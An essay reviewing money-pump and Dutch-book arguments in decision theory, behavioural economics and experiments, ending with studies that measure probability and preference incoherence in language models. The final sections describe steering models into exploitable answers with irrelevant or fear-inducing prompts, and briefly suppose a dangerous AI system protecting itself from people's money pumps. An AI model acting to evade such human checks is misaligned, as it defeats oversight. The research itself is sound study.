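Evidential agents can also pay to control their later choices. Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. Once an evidential agent has seen what is in them, its choice gives it no new evidence about their contents, so it takes both. Before looking, it would pay to commit itself to taking only one, because the commitment is evidence that the million is there. But it could have refused to pay and still taken only one box after looking. It would then have had the same prize without the fee, whatever the boxes held, so it suffers a sure loss compared with an option it had.

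Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that evidential agents change their minds in this way, but they think it matters that the evidential agent learns what is in the boxes between its two decisions, whereas the causal agent learns nothing relevant between Monday and Tuesday. The causal agent also ends up with less money than it started with, while the evidential agent expects to leave with nearly a million dollars. These differences strengthen the case against causal decision theory, but they don't show that evidential agents never pay for something they could have had for free.

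*Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson, 2024) describes a game in which evidential agents earn less on average. The agent sees the result of a coin toss and says "Up" or "Down". A demon then guesses which side came up. It can't see the coin, but it has predicted how the agent will respond to each result.

| Coin and choice | Demon guesses correctly | Demon guesses wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
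| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 28 | 40 |
| Tails, Down | 44 | 0 |

After heads, every agent says "Up". After tails, an evidential agent says "Down". It expects the demon to have foreseen this and to guess correctly, which would give the agent 44, while "Up" would give it 34 on average. Its answers therefore reveal how the coin landed, and it earns an average of 42. An agent that follows a causal theory by Dmitri Gallow always says "Up". The demon learns nothing from this and has to guess at random, so the agent earns an average of 127.

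The evidential agent's shortfall is not a sure loss, because that agent does better than the other when the coin lands tails. Weatherson concludes that earning more in one game is weak evidence for a theory of this kind, not that Gallow's theory is right. The evidential agent would earn more if the prize of 400 were less than 60, even though that prize is available only after heads, when both agents make the same choice.

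The problem may extend beyond these two theories. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that the assumptions used to show that they are inconsistent over time would also show this of every other decision theory that satisfies a certain pair of attractive principles. If so, an agent can't avoid the charge of inconsistency just by switching between causal and evidential reasoning.

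### Satan's apple

Even without a predictor, an agent with coherent preferences can do badly if the offers never end. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. She wants above all to stay, and after that she wants as much apple as possible.

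Satan points out that she should take the first piece whatever she does about the others. If she takes finitely many of the others, she can have the first piece as well without penalty. If she takes infinitely many, she will have to leave anyway, so she is still better off with the first piece. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so she takes them all and has to leave.

If Eve has to choose all her pieces at once, Satan's argument fails. With finitely many combinations, one would be best, and it would have to include every piece that is always worth taking. With infinitely many pieces, there is no best combination, because whatever finite number she takes, one more would be better. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve doesn't have to take each piece just because taking it is better whatever else she does.

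The case is harder if she decides about one piece at a time, with ever shorter gaps between decisions so that she finishes within an hour. She could plan to stop after a million pieces, but taking the next one would still seem harmless. If she can't bind herself and is certain that no choice will affect her later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues hold that she is rationally required to take every piece. They attribute this to her inability to commit herself rather than to irrationality. A commitment would also have to be perfect, because if it left even a one-in-ten-million chance of her taking each later piece, independently of the others, she would take infinitely many with probability 1.

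Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defence of the usual decision rules. In his view, a rule that leads agents to disaster may be at fault even if it does so only when they can't bind themselves.

### Can foresight protect an agent from endless offers?

Gustafsson uses a money pump to argue that an agent that maximises expected utility can be exploited. The agent starts with A, and a trader makes an endless series of offers, each adding more money. The agent can stop at any time and keep what it has gained. But if it accepts every offer, it must return all the added money and pay a fee, which leaves it with A−.

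Backward induction normally starts at the last offer, and this series doesn't have one. Gustafsson therefore argues by contradiction.

1. Suppose rationality required the agent to accept every offer.
2. At the first offer, it would predict that it was going to accept all the later ones, so accepting would mean ending up with A−.
3. Refusing would leave it with A, which it prefers, so it should refuse. This contradicts the supposition.

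To show that accepting every offer isn't even permissible, he adds a precautionary rule. An agent may not choose a move if later rational choices could lead to an outcome worse than any that could rationally follow from the alternative. Accepting the first offer would break this rule if the agent could then rationally accept all the others.

This leaves open where the agent should stop. Gustafsson tentatively suggests that it should keep A, because any reason for stopping after a particular number of trades would be arbitrary. The agent would then miss out on some free money but pay nothing.

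The proof assumes that a refusal ends the series, so it doesn't help Eve. If she refuses the first piece, Satan still offers her the second. If she also expects to take all the later pieces whatever she does now, she can foresee only that she will have to leave in any case. A trader who keeps making offers after a refusal gets around an agent's foresight in the same way.

Foresight also doesn't help when someone offers an infinite number of bets at once. In another of Arntzenius and colleagues' examples, a man offers bets on how many tosses it will take for a fair coin to land tails. These are the first four bets.

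| Bet | Wins | Loses | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 if it takes one toss | $1 if tails never comes | $1.50 |
| 2 | $9 if it takes two tosses | $4 if it takes one | $0.25 |
| 3 | $21 if it takes three tosses | $10 if it takes two | $0.125 |
| 4 | $45 if it takes four tosses | $22 if it takes three | $0.0625 |

Every bet is favourable, but someone who takes them all loses $1 for certain. If the coin takes two tosses, for example, the bettor wins $9 on the second bet and loses $10 on the third. This doesn't conflict with Kemeny and Lehman's proof, which covers only finite sets of bets. Someone who took only the first four bets would win $45 if the coin took four tosses. The stakes also have to grow without limit to make a loss certain, and by the thirtieth bet the bettor could lose over $1.6 billion. An agent whose utility has an upper limit would eventually turn down the bets,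 but such a limit wouldn't help Eve, who can never eat more than one apple.

*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* uses Eve's story to question money-pump arguments in general, because she can be money-pumped even though her preferences have no obvious defect. The paper concludes that if neither commitment nor a better account of deliberation can protect her from the pump, money-pump arguments are invalid.

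Limiting the arguments to finite series is a reasonable answer, because a loss is evidence of a fault only if agents without the fault can avoid the loss. In Gustafsson's endless series, every agent must miss a sure gain. An agent that stops after a million trades would have had more money after one more, and an agent that never stops has to pay. In a finite series, an agent with coherent preferences can always find a best plan. For example, if Satan had cut the apple into a million pieces, Eve could have taken them all and stayed in the Garden.

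## What happens when tastes change with time, and have people lost money this way?

The argument that an agent that maximises expected utility is safe assumes that its tastes stay the same. But people's tastes often change just because time passes. In Harvard Magazine's *Purse Strings of the Heart*, the economist David Laibson describes people who plan to cut back on sweets tomorrow. When the next day comes and someone hands them a slice of chocolate cake, they eat it and decide to start a day later.

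Economists call this *present bias*, which means giving extra weight to whatever is immediate. In the usual model, a series of rewards u₀ today, u₁ tomorrow and so on is worth

u₀ + β(u₁ + u₂ + …),

where β is less than 1. If β is ½, the agent halves the value of everything that isn't immediate. Today it gives days 1 and 2 equal weight, but when day 1 arrives, it gives that day twice the weight of day 2. It may therefore prefer a larger, later reward now and switch to a smaller one when that becomes available. This is a preference reversal, but unlike an ambiguity-averse agent, this agent doesn't have to learn anything to change its mind.

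Ordinary impatience doesn't have this effect. If an agent halves the value of a reward for each day it has to wait, then today it values $10 paid on day 2 at $2.50 and $6 paid on day 1 at $3. On day 1 it values them at $5 and $6, so it prefers the $6 both today and on day 1.

Robert Strotz analysed changing tastes in the 1950s, and in 1968 Robert Pollak distinguished naive planners from sophisticated ones. Peter Hammond applied the distinction to decision trees in 1976, using the example of a potential addict who would like to try a drug and then stop. The naive person starts taking it, while the sophisticated person foresees addiction and abstains. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin used the two types to study present bias in 1999. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) explains that naive people, in this research, overestimate how patient they will be.

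### Seven dollars or ten

Suppose an agent with β = ½ owns a payment of $7 due on day 1. Today, day 0, a trader offers to swap it for $10 due on day 2. On day 1, the trader will offer $6 immediately in exchange for the promised $10. The agent knows all this.

| Payment | Value on day 0 | Value on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $7 on day 1 | $3.50 | $7 |
| $10 on day 2 | $5 | $5 |
| $6 on day 1 | $3 | $6 |

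A myopic agent accepts both offers because each gives it something it prefers at the time. A naive agent accepts the first because it plans to wait for the $10, then gives up the plan on day 1. Both end up with $6 on a day when they could have had $7. A sophisticated agent foresees the second trade. It values the $6 it would end up with at $3 and the $7 at $3.50, so it keeps the $7.

The trader could take more. A promise of $7.02 on day 2 would be enough to get the agent to accept the first trade, and $3.52 on day 1 would be enough to buy the promise back. The agent would lose almost half its money, and the trader would lose only two cents if the agent refused to sell.

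Now suppose the agent already holds the $10 due on day 2 and knows that the $6 offer is coming. The sophisticated agent predicts that it will accept the $6, which is worth $3 to it today. It would rather have $9 on day 2, worth $4.50 today, so it agrees to give the trader $1 of the $10 to withdraw the offer. It would agree to any fee below $4. As in the upfront pump, the agent pays even though it could have kept the whole $10 by turning down the $6.

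A naive agent wouldn't pay this fee, because it expects to refuse the $6. On day 1 it takes the money. This is a mistake by its day 0 preferences but not by its day 1 preferences, so it hasn't clearly suffered a sure loss. When tastes change, whether an agent is worse off by its own preferences depends on which day's preferences we use. By the strictest standard, an agent suffers a sure loss only if it does worse by every day's preferences. The naive agent in the first case meets this standard, since it gets $6 instead of $7 on the same day. So does the sophisticated agent in the second, which gets $9 instead of $10.

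### Traders who compete

In *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) describes an agent with 3 units to consume on day 1, 2 on day 2 and 1 on day 3. The agent again halves the value of later days. Its satisfaction from each day is the logarithm of what it consumes that day, so each extra unit adds less than the one before.

1. On day 1, the naive agent wants equal amounts on days 2 and 3. A trader offers it 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 units for the three days, which is just good enough for it to accept.
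2. On day 2, it wants twice as much that day as the next. The trader offers 1.84 and 0.92 units in place of the remaining 1.46 and 1.46, and it accepts again.

The agent ends up with less on every day than it started with, and the trader has gained a third of a unit.

Laibson notes that a sophisticated agent would avoid this loss. This holds here only because the agent starts with twice as much on day 2 as on day 3, which is the split it will want on day 2. If it started with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for the three days, it would know that on day 2 it would accept 2.29 units for day 2 and 1.14 for day 3 in place of 2 and 1.5. On day 1, it would give up about 0.16 units to prevent this trade, although it could keep everything by refusing the trade on day 2.

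The trader in Laibson's example has no competitors, so he can offer the worst terms the agent will accept. If traders compete, they end up exchanging units one for one. The naive agent then moves half a unit from day 2 to day 3, moves it back a day later at the same price, and has 3, 2 and 1 again. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) generalizes this result by proving that in a competitive market, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with, however wrong they are about their own future behaviour.

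Competition would also help the agent with the promise of $10, since rival traders would bid more than $6 for it. If other traders were coming, the agent would gain nothing by paying one to stay away, but it would lose less by selling because their bids would be higher.

The protection has limits. In an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that when trading has a cost, Dutch books become plausible for people who mispredict their own behaviour. The naive agent above would pay that cost twice to end up where it began. The protection also requires *time-separable* preferences, meaning roughly that consumption on one day doesn't affect how much the agent values consumption on another. Habits violate this condition. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives an alternative condition under which consumers are safe in a market.

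Competitive trading can also leave the agent worse off without anyone profiting. If Laibson's agent starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units to consume on days 1, 2 and 3, it ends up with 3, 2 and 1, even if it is sophisticated. On day 1 it expects to bring consumption forward on day 2 whatever it does now, so it brings some forward on day 1 too. Laibson doesn't call this a Dutch book, because the total is still six units. But the agent suffers a sure loss even by the strictest standard, because on each of the three days it prefers its original allocation, which it could have kept by never trading.

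### Gyms, loans and bank fees

Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied 7,752 members of three American health clubs in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006). Members who paid a flat fee of over $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 per visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 per visit. On average, they missed out on $600 in savings over their membership.

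Naivety could explain this, since someone who expects to exercise often will find the flat fee attractive. But choosing the flat fee isn't clearly a sure loss. A member who went more than about seven times a month would have saved money, and some people may choose the fee because it makes each extra visit free and so encourages them to go.

A lender can exploit the same mistake more directly. Suppose a borrower with β = ½, which counts future payments at half their value, can choose between two loans of the same size. The first requires either $100 on day 1 or $150 on day 2, and the second requires $110 on day 2. On day 0, a naive borrower expects to repay the first loan on day 1, so it counts the repayments as $50 and $55 and takes the first loan. On day 1, paying $100 immediately seems worse than paying $150 the next day, which it counts as $75, so it waits. It then pays $150 on day 2,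 when the other loan would have required $110, and this is a sure loss by the strictest standard. A sophisticated borrower would take the second loan.

In *Exploiting Naivete about Self-Control in the Credit Market*, Paul Heidhues and Botond Kőszegi model loan contracts like those for credit cards and subprime mortgages. In their model, competing lenders offer good terms for early repayment but charge penalties for late repayment, and present-biased borrowers repay late. These borrowers borrow too much, judged by their own long-run preferences.

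Competition between lenders doesn't prevent this. Suppose lenders need $100 on day 2 to break even, and one lets the borrower repay either $51 on day 1 or $100 on day 2. The naive borrower expects to pay the $51, but delays when day 1 comes because $100 a day later then counts as only $50. The lender makes no profit, so the borrower pays a fair price. But the borrower took the loan thinking it would cost about half as much, and may have borrowed more as a result. If no lender offered a cheaper loan, this isn't a sure loss of the kind in the first example.

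A penalty for late repayment doesn't prove that borrowers are naive. Chatterjee and Garrett consider borrowers whose patience varies from one period to the next, but who plan consistently for each possibility. They find that lenders offer these borrowers similar contracts, with worse terms for those who turn out to be impatient, even when the borrowers correctly predict how often they will be impatient. In that case, a regulator facing the same constraints as the lenders couldn't make the borrowers better off.

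Competition may also fail to remove hidden fees, as Laibson shows with a model he developed with Xavier Gabaix. Suppose a bank account costs $100 to provide, and half the customers will run up $40 in fees that they don't foresee. Competing banks will charge $80 to open an account, so these customers pay $120 in total. The others pay $80 and avoid the fees with $10 worth of effort. A rival bank that explained the fees and charged a flat $100 would gain nothing, because customers who understood the fees could stay with their current bank and spend only $90. The customers who pay $120 lose money because they know less than the bank, so their loss doesn't pass the fair test for a money pump.

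### Experiments that traded against people

Psychologists also use the term "preference reversal" when someone chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet they rejected. A trader could exploit this mismatch, even though it doesn't involve a change over time.

In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein talked to a student about two bets. Bet A gives an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise loses 150. Bet B gives a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points and otherwise loses 100. Both are worth about 385 points on average. The student always chose B, but he valued A at 550 points and B at 400.

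Lichtenstein talks him through a money pump. He pays 550 points for A, swaps it for B, and sells B for 401, which leaves him with no bet and 149 fewer points. Halfway through, he says, "I'm losing money", but he still agrees to the sale. Afterwards he says that he might change something, but that he would still be happier playing B and that a price below 400 for A doesn't feel right.

Many people choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews the early experiments. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, people did this 42.5% of the time and the opposite only 3.1% of the time. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding by paying people according to their answers. Among people who had chosen the safer bet, 56% of answers were inconsistent without real stakes and 70% with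 them.

Some experimenters then took participants' money through such trades in the laboratory. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) did this in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, as did Chu and Chu (1990) in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes how Chu and Chu made participants with inconsistent answers lose money through a cycle of trades. The participants quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they applied the lesson to new pairs of bets. In a later experiment by Todd Cherry and Jason Shogren, hypothetical examples of money pumps had a similar effect, though nobody lost real money.

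These losses were certain, but the experimenters enforced the trades based on earlier answers, so we don't know whether people would have accepted the trades one by one if they had known the whole series. The results do show that people can learn to be consistent by losing money. When Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets in which nobody exploited the inconsistency, it did not fade.

Some of the inconsistency may be random error. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2013), in *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*, tested a model in which each person really prefers one bet but sometimes makes mistakes in choosing or pricing. The model can't explain Lichtenstein and Slovic's first results. If q is the share of people who prefer the safer bet, those results would require q(1 − q) to be about 0.29, but its maximum is 0.25. The model generally fits experiments with real payments, even though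 people were inconsistent almost as often in them (36% of 3,185 cases, compared with 41% of 4,644 cases without such payments). A trader can profit from random mistakes too, but can't count on the same person repeating them.

### What a trader could take from grocery shoppers

Economists have also estimated how much money a trader could take from people in everyday life. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) gives a simple example with two goods, here called apples and oranges. In the first month, apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and a shopper buys one apple and two oranges for $5. In the second month, the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys two apples and one orange, again for $5. Each month, the other month's basket would have cost only $4. A trader who bought the cheaper basket each month and sold the shopper the one they wanted would make $2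 over the two months and have no fruit left over.

In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) divide this profit by the shopper's spending to get a *money pump index*, which here is $2 ÷ $10, or 20%. They calculated the index from the food purchases of 494 American households over 104 weeks, grouped into four-week periods. They found inconsistent purchases in 396 households, but the typical index was only about 6%, or $12.80 for a household spending the average $213 a month.

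Changing tastes should increase the index, so Echenique and colleagues checked whether it was higher between seasons with different demand for ice cream. It was 1.52% between summer and winter and 2.16% between winter and spring, so there was no sign that seasonal tastes caused the inconsistencies. They also couldn't rule out that the households were fully consistent and that the apparent inconsistencies came from errors in the recorded prices, which left out coupons. Their test tends to miss real violations, but even when they assumed price errors a fifth as large, only about 5% of the violations were too big for those errors to explain.

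The index averages over separate inconsistencies, so it doesn't measure the most a trader could take. Echenique and colleagues looked only at cycles of up to four purchases, because 26 periods allow about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles. In a comment on *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show that even the average is hard to compute for large datasets. Lanier and colleagues instead calculate the largest total profit. They prove that in the long run, a trader who knows only how often each set of prices and each basket occurs can earn as much per period as one who foresees every purchase.

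None of these households lost money to a trader, and Echenique and colleagues call the trader in their paper a fictional character. The households might have saved money by buying the same baskets in a different order, but only if they had known future prices. The index therefore measures a possible loss in hindsight, not a sure loss that a shopper could have foreseen.

Real money pumps seem to be rare. Loomes and colleagues think that open ones usually occur only in confidence tricks, and that people protect themselves more through simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, than through consistent preferences. In a 2013 forum discussion, *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, participants struggled to find clear cases. Gambling didn't convince everyone, because gamblers may be paying for the excitement. One of the closest examples involved an acquaintance who, every few months,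 would buy a new games console, realise he couldn't pay his rent, and sell it for much less than he had paid.

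## Do language models have beliefs and preferences that can be exploited?

A language model is a program trained to predict text. Researchers can test one for inconsistency much more thoroughly than a shopper, because it will answer thousands of questions about bets and choices. In most tests, they ask the model for the probabilities of related events and look for Dutch books.

### The largest guaranteed profit

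Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that if someone states probabilities for a finite number of events, a bookmaker has a Dutch book against them if and only if no probability distribution fits all the statements at once. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that we can therefore check a model's probabilities for consistency without knowing how the events turn out.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn the theorem into a measurement. They divide the possibilities into the finest outcomes that the events distinguish. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The bookmaker buys a ticket that pays bᵢ dollars if event i happens, at a price of bᵢpᵢ. A negative bᵢ means selling a ticket. The bookmaker picks the stakes that make the worst outcome as good as possible:

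max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The limit on total stakes keeps the profit finite. Finding the largest guaranteed profit is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly, and that profit is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

In one of their examples, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall in a certain range below zero, 0.3833 for a range above zero, and 0.8167 for the two ranges together. The first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833. The bookmaker buys a $1 ticket on each range for a total of 78.33 cents and sells a $1 ticket on the two together for 81.67 cents. If the return falls in either range, the bookmaker collects a dollar on one ticket and pays a dollar on another. If it falls outside both, no ticket pays. The bookmaker keeps 3.34 cents in every case, or 1.11 cents for each of the three dollars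 staked.

The same number measures how far the answers are from being coherent. The three probabilities become coherent if the first two each rise by 0.0111 and the third falls by 0.0111, and they can't be made coherent if every change is smaller than that. Andrews and Sarkar show that, in general, the guaranteed profit per dollar equals the smallest amount by which we must be free to move each probability to make the whole set coherent.

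### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 answers from 15 models. The questions covered 100 stock-days, each one stock on one day in late 2025. The model saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns and gave the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Four basic ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the certain and impossible ones. In the main test, each question went to a separate session, so the model couldn't see its other answers. The newest models tested, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are earlier versions of today's leading models.

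GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, was the most coherent. The average guaranteed profit against it was 0.0021 per unit staked, or about a fifth of a cent per dollar. The average against Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model, was 0.199, almost a hundred times as much. Making Mistral's answers coherent would require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points on average.

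A bookmaker would struggle to profit from GPT-OSS-120B's small inconsistencies. If the model bought tickets for one cent less than its stated probability and sold them for one cent more, this margin would exceed the average guaranteed profit on 94 of the 100 stock-days. The same margin would give Mistral Small 3.2 little protection.

The more coherent models also forecast more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy. But the models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Their Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Memorization may explain part of the correlation, because several of the models have training data from after the stock-days, and a model that had memorized a return would give answers that were both correct and coherent. Coherence alone doesn't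 make a forecast accurate, since a model that gave a probability of 1 to every stock rising by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent and almost always wrong.

Andrews and Sarkar's bets are simultaneous, and nobody traded with the models. The models never saw the bets, so we don't know whether they would have added up the payoffs and declined.

### Linked events and irrelevant remarks

Questions that link events produced more incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about the returns of two stocks on the same day, the guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B rose by 0.0024, which is more than the average profit against the model in the main test. Some increase was expected, because more events give the bookmaker more bets to choose from. To account for this, they compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the events were linked. The closely linked sets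 were still more exploitable, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

Irrelevant remarks from the user could raise the profit about tenfold. The largest effects came from the user saying that their gut feeling was around 70% or that they felt optimistic, but even a remark about having had coffee made a significant difference. If a model would otherwise give an event and its opposite 50% each, a suggested 70% could move both answers towards 70%, making them add up to more than 100%. A bookmaker who can write part of the prompt may therefore be able to create a Dutch book where none existed.

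Models make some kinds of probability errors more often than others. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested whether five models ever rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone. In English, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never did, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%. On questions about doses and responses, where a larger dose should move the probability steadily in one direction, all five reversed the order in roughly 30% of cases. These dose errors don't necessarily allow a Dutch book, because the rules of probability don't determine how a response depends on a dose.

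### One conversation or many

Much of this incoherence depends on asking the questions separately. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions in a single query, the guaranteed profit almost disappeared.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) compared the probabilities that models gave in separate chats with those they gave within one chat. They used 30 scenarios about future events, ten for each of three rules. Two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability, the probabilities of all the possibilities should add up to 100%, and if one event guarantees another, the second should be at least as likely as the first. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B, which are small or older models. Across separate chats, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. Within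 one chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini, and Gemma failed in only one of the 30 scenarios.

Separate sessions of a model are like Rabinowicz's married couple, who trade separately. Each session may make trades that are reasonable by themselves, but it has no record of what the others have agreed to. An exploiter whose offer is refused can also open a new session and repeat the offer to a model that has no record of the refusal.

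### Do models have cyclic preferences?

According to Andrews, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025), cyclic preferences in language models allow money pumps, just as incoherent probabilities allow Dutch books. But several studies suggest that such cycles are uncommon in simple choices.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 a total of 60,000 choices between gambles. A typical choice was between a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 and an 8 in 24 chance of $4.75. Psychologists had used the same gambles to look for cycles in people. Since a model may answer the same question differently each time, Song and colleagues used two standards of consistency:

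- Under the first, a model fails if it usually picks A over B and B over C but usually picks C over A.
- Under the second, a model may use a different ranking each time, as long as every ranking is free of cycles.

Of 600 results, only 11 gave substantial evidence of a violation, one under the first standard and ten under the second. All 11 came from versions tuned for conversation or following instructions, and seven came from one small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and had to answer without reasoning first.

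Choices between moral values were less orderly. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of moral dilemmas each. In 36 of the 60 results, a model's choices fit a single ranking of moral principles. GPT-5.2, which is now about a year old, did best, with choices that fit a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets. A model's consistency depended on how severe the situations were and on the order of the options.

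Researchers disagree about whether preferences become more coherent as models get larger. In a study from early 2025, Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of statements and, as Andrews reports, found that larger models largely satisfied the axioms of expected utility theory. Even the largest models in that study are far behind today's. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, June 2026) systematically varied these choices and concluded that earlier work may have overstated the coherence. A model could rank the original statements consistently and still choose differently when a detail changed. The paper also found that models were less incoherent when they could reason before answering.

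Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found the same benefit of reasoning when they tested several families of models on the four standard axioms. They also examined one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. When given the odds, it chose almost exactly by expected value, but it strongly preferred a known 50% chance to an unknown chance.

This doesn't show that a trader could get the model to pay to avoid information. The two bets had the same expected value, so the model may have used the known odds only to break a tie. If so, Elga and Gustafsson's money pump wouldn't work on it.

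Prompts could also change the model's preferences. When Tak and colleagues used a prompt that simulated fear, Qwen3-4B stopped gambling. Suppose it owns a ticket with a 10% chance of $100, which it would normally keep rather than sell for $5. A trader could use the fear prompt, buy the ticket for $5, and sell it back for almost $10 once the prompt's effect had ended. None of these studies tried this. It wouldn't pass the fair test for a money pump because the preferences change between offers, but the model would still lose almost $5.

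### Must a next-word predictor be exploitable?

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that making models larger can't remove these problems. A language model calculates how likely each word is to come next, then picks the most likely one or draws one at random. Goldstein thinks picking the most likely description of an action differs from picking the best action.

In his example, A and B can't both be true, and the model considers three hypotheses about their probabilities.

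| Hypothesis | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The most likely answer is 30% for A and 40% for B. For "A or B" it is only 30%, because the second and third hypotheses both give that probability and together outweigh the first. The model pays $30 for a $100 ticket on A and $40 for one on B, and sells a ticket on "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel, so it loses $40. A person with the same uncertainty would average the hypotheses and answer 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which is coherent.

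Preferences can be inconsistent in a similar way. Suppose the model gives a weight of 40% to the ranking A > B > C and 20% each to B > C > A, C > A > B, and C > B > A. It then favours A over B, B over C, and C over A, each by 60% to 40%. Majority votes can produce a cycle for the same reason, even if every voter has a consistent ranking.

The argument assumes the model is unsure which answer to give. If one hypothesis or ranking has more than half the weight, a model that always gives its likeliest answer will follow that one every time and be consistent. Goldstein thinks training prevents such certainty because it penalises extreme predictions and uses such varied text. But a model that reasons first can do the averaging before it answers. If it works out that the answer is 21% and then gives almost all the weight to "21%", the inconsistency disappears.

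Andrews and Sarkar's results suggest that this assumption often fails. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of their questions, even though they had set it to choose words at random. Its answers were still slightly incoherent, so most of its errors must have a cause other than this randomness.

The evidence on cycles is mixed. Goldstein's four rankings would pass Song and colleagues' second standard, because each ranking is consistent, but they would fail the first. Only one of 300 results clearly did so. However, gambles may be an easy case, because a model can rank them by expected value. The moral dilemmas fit Goldstein's argument better, because 24 of the 60 results didn't match any single ranking. Goldstein describes one way a model can become exploitable but doesn't show that every model must be.

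Goldstein accepts that a model may be coherent within one conversation, where it can see its earlier answers. He suggests that each conversation might have its own agent, with beliefs and desires that the underlying model lacks. Filbry and colleagues' results fit this view. They also weaken his proposal that people could use money pumps to take resources from a dangerous AI system, since the system might protect itself by keeping a record of its trades.

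### Where the training goes wrong

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves a narrower result about models trained only to predict text. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it, each in a recognisable style. A perfect predictor agrees with the claim with 75% probability when a question's style points to the first author with 75% probability, and with 25% probability when the style points equally strongly to the second. A bookmaker can use the first style to sell the model a ticket for 75 cents that pays $1 if the claim is true, then use the second style to buy it back for 25 cents, gaining 50 cents either way.

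More data wouldn't help, because the predictions are already perfect. Style is good evidence of who is writing but not of whether the claim is true. The earlier *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) predicted Dutch books for a different reason, namely that language models handle negation badly and give different probabilities to equivalent sentences.

Dragonevskiy measured both problems in four small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Bets on the same claim in a Russian and an English format earned an average guaranteed profit of 0.15 per unit staked against the smallest model and 0.064 against the largest. The largest model was nearly perfect on capital cities, but when it compared the heights of mountains or the lengths of rivers, the typical profit was 0.43 to 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5.

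### Reducing incoherence

The most direct remedy is to train a model against a bookmaker. Dragonevskiy did this with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, penalising it for the profit that the best available bets would earn. After training, bets on a claim and its negation typically earned 0.003 per unit staked, compared with 0.33 against models trained only to answer factual questions. However, half of the runs made the model more coherent but less accurate. This can happen because a model that gives every claim and its negation a probability of 50% is perfectly coherent but useless for telling true claims from false ones.

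In a second experiment, Dragonevskiy added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on known facts. Over ten runs, the typical profit from claims and their negations was 0.0015, compared with 0.28 for models trained without the two penalties, and both groups answered new factual questions about equally well. The accuracy penalty alone reduced the profit to 0.12 but did not reduce differences between the Russian and English formats, which required the bookmaker. The method was less reliable for models with 7 billion parameters, and one of four runs collapsed.

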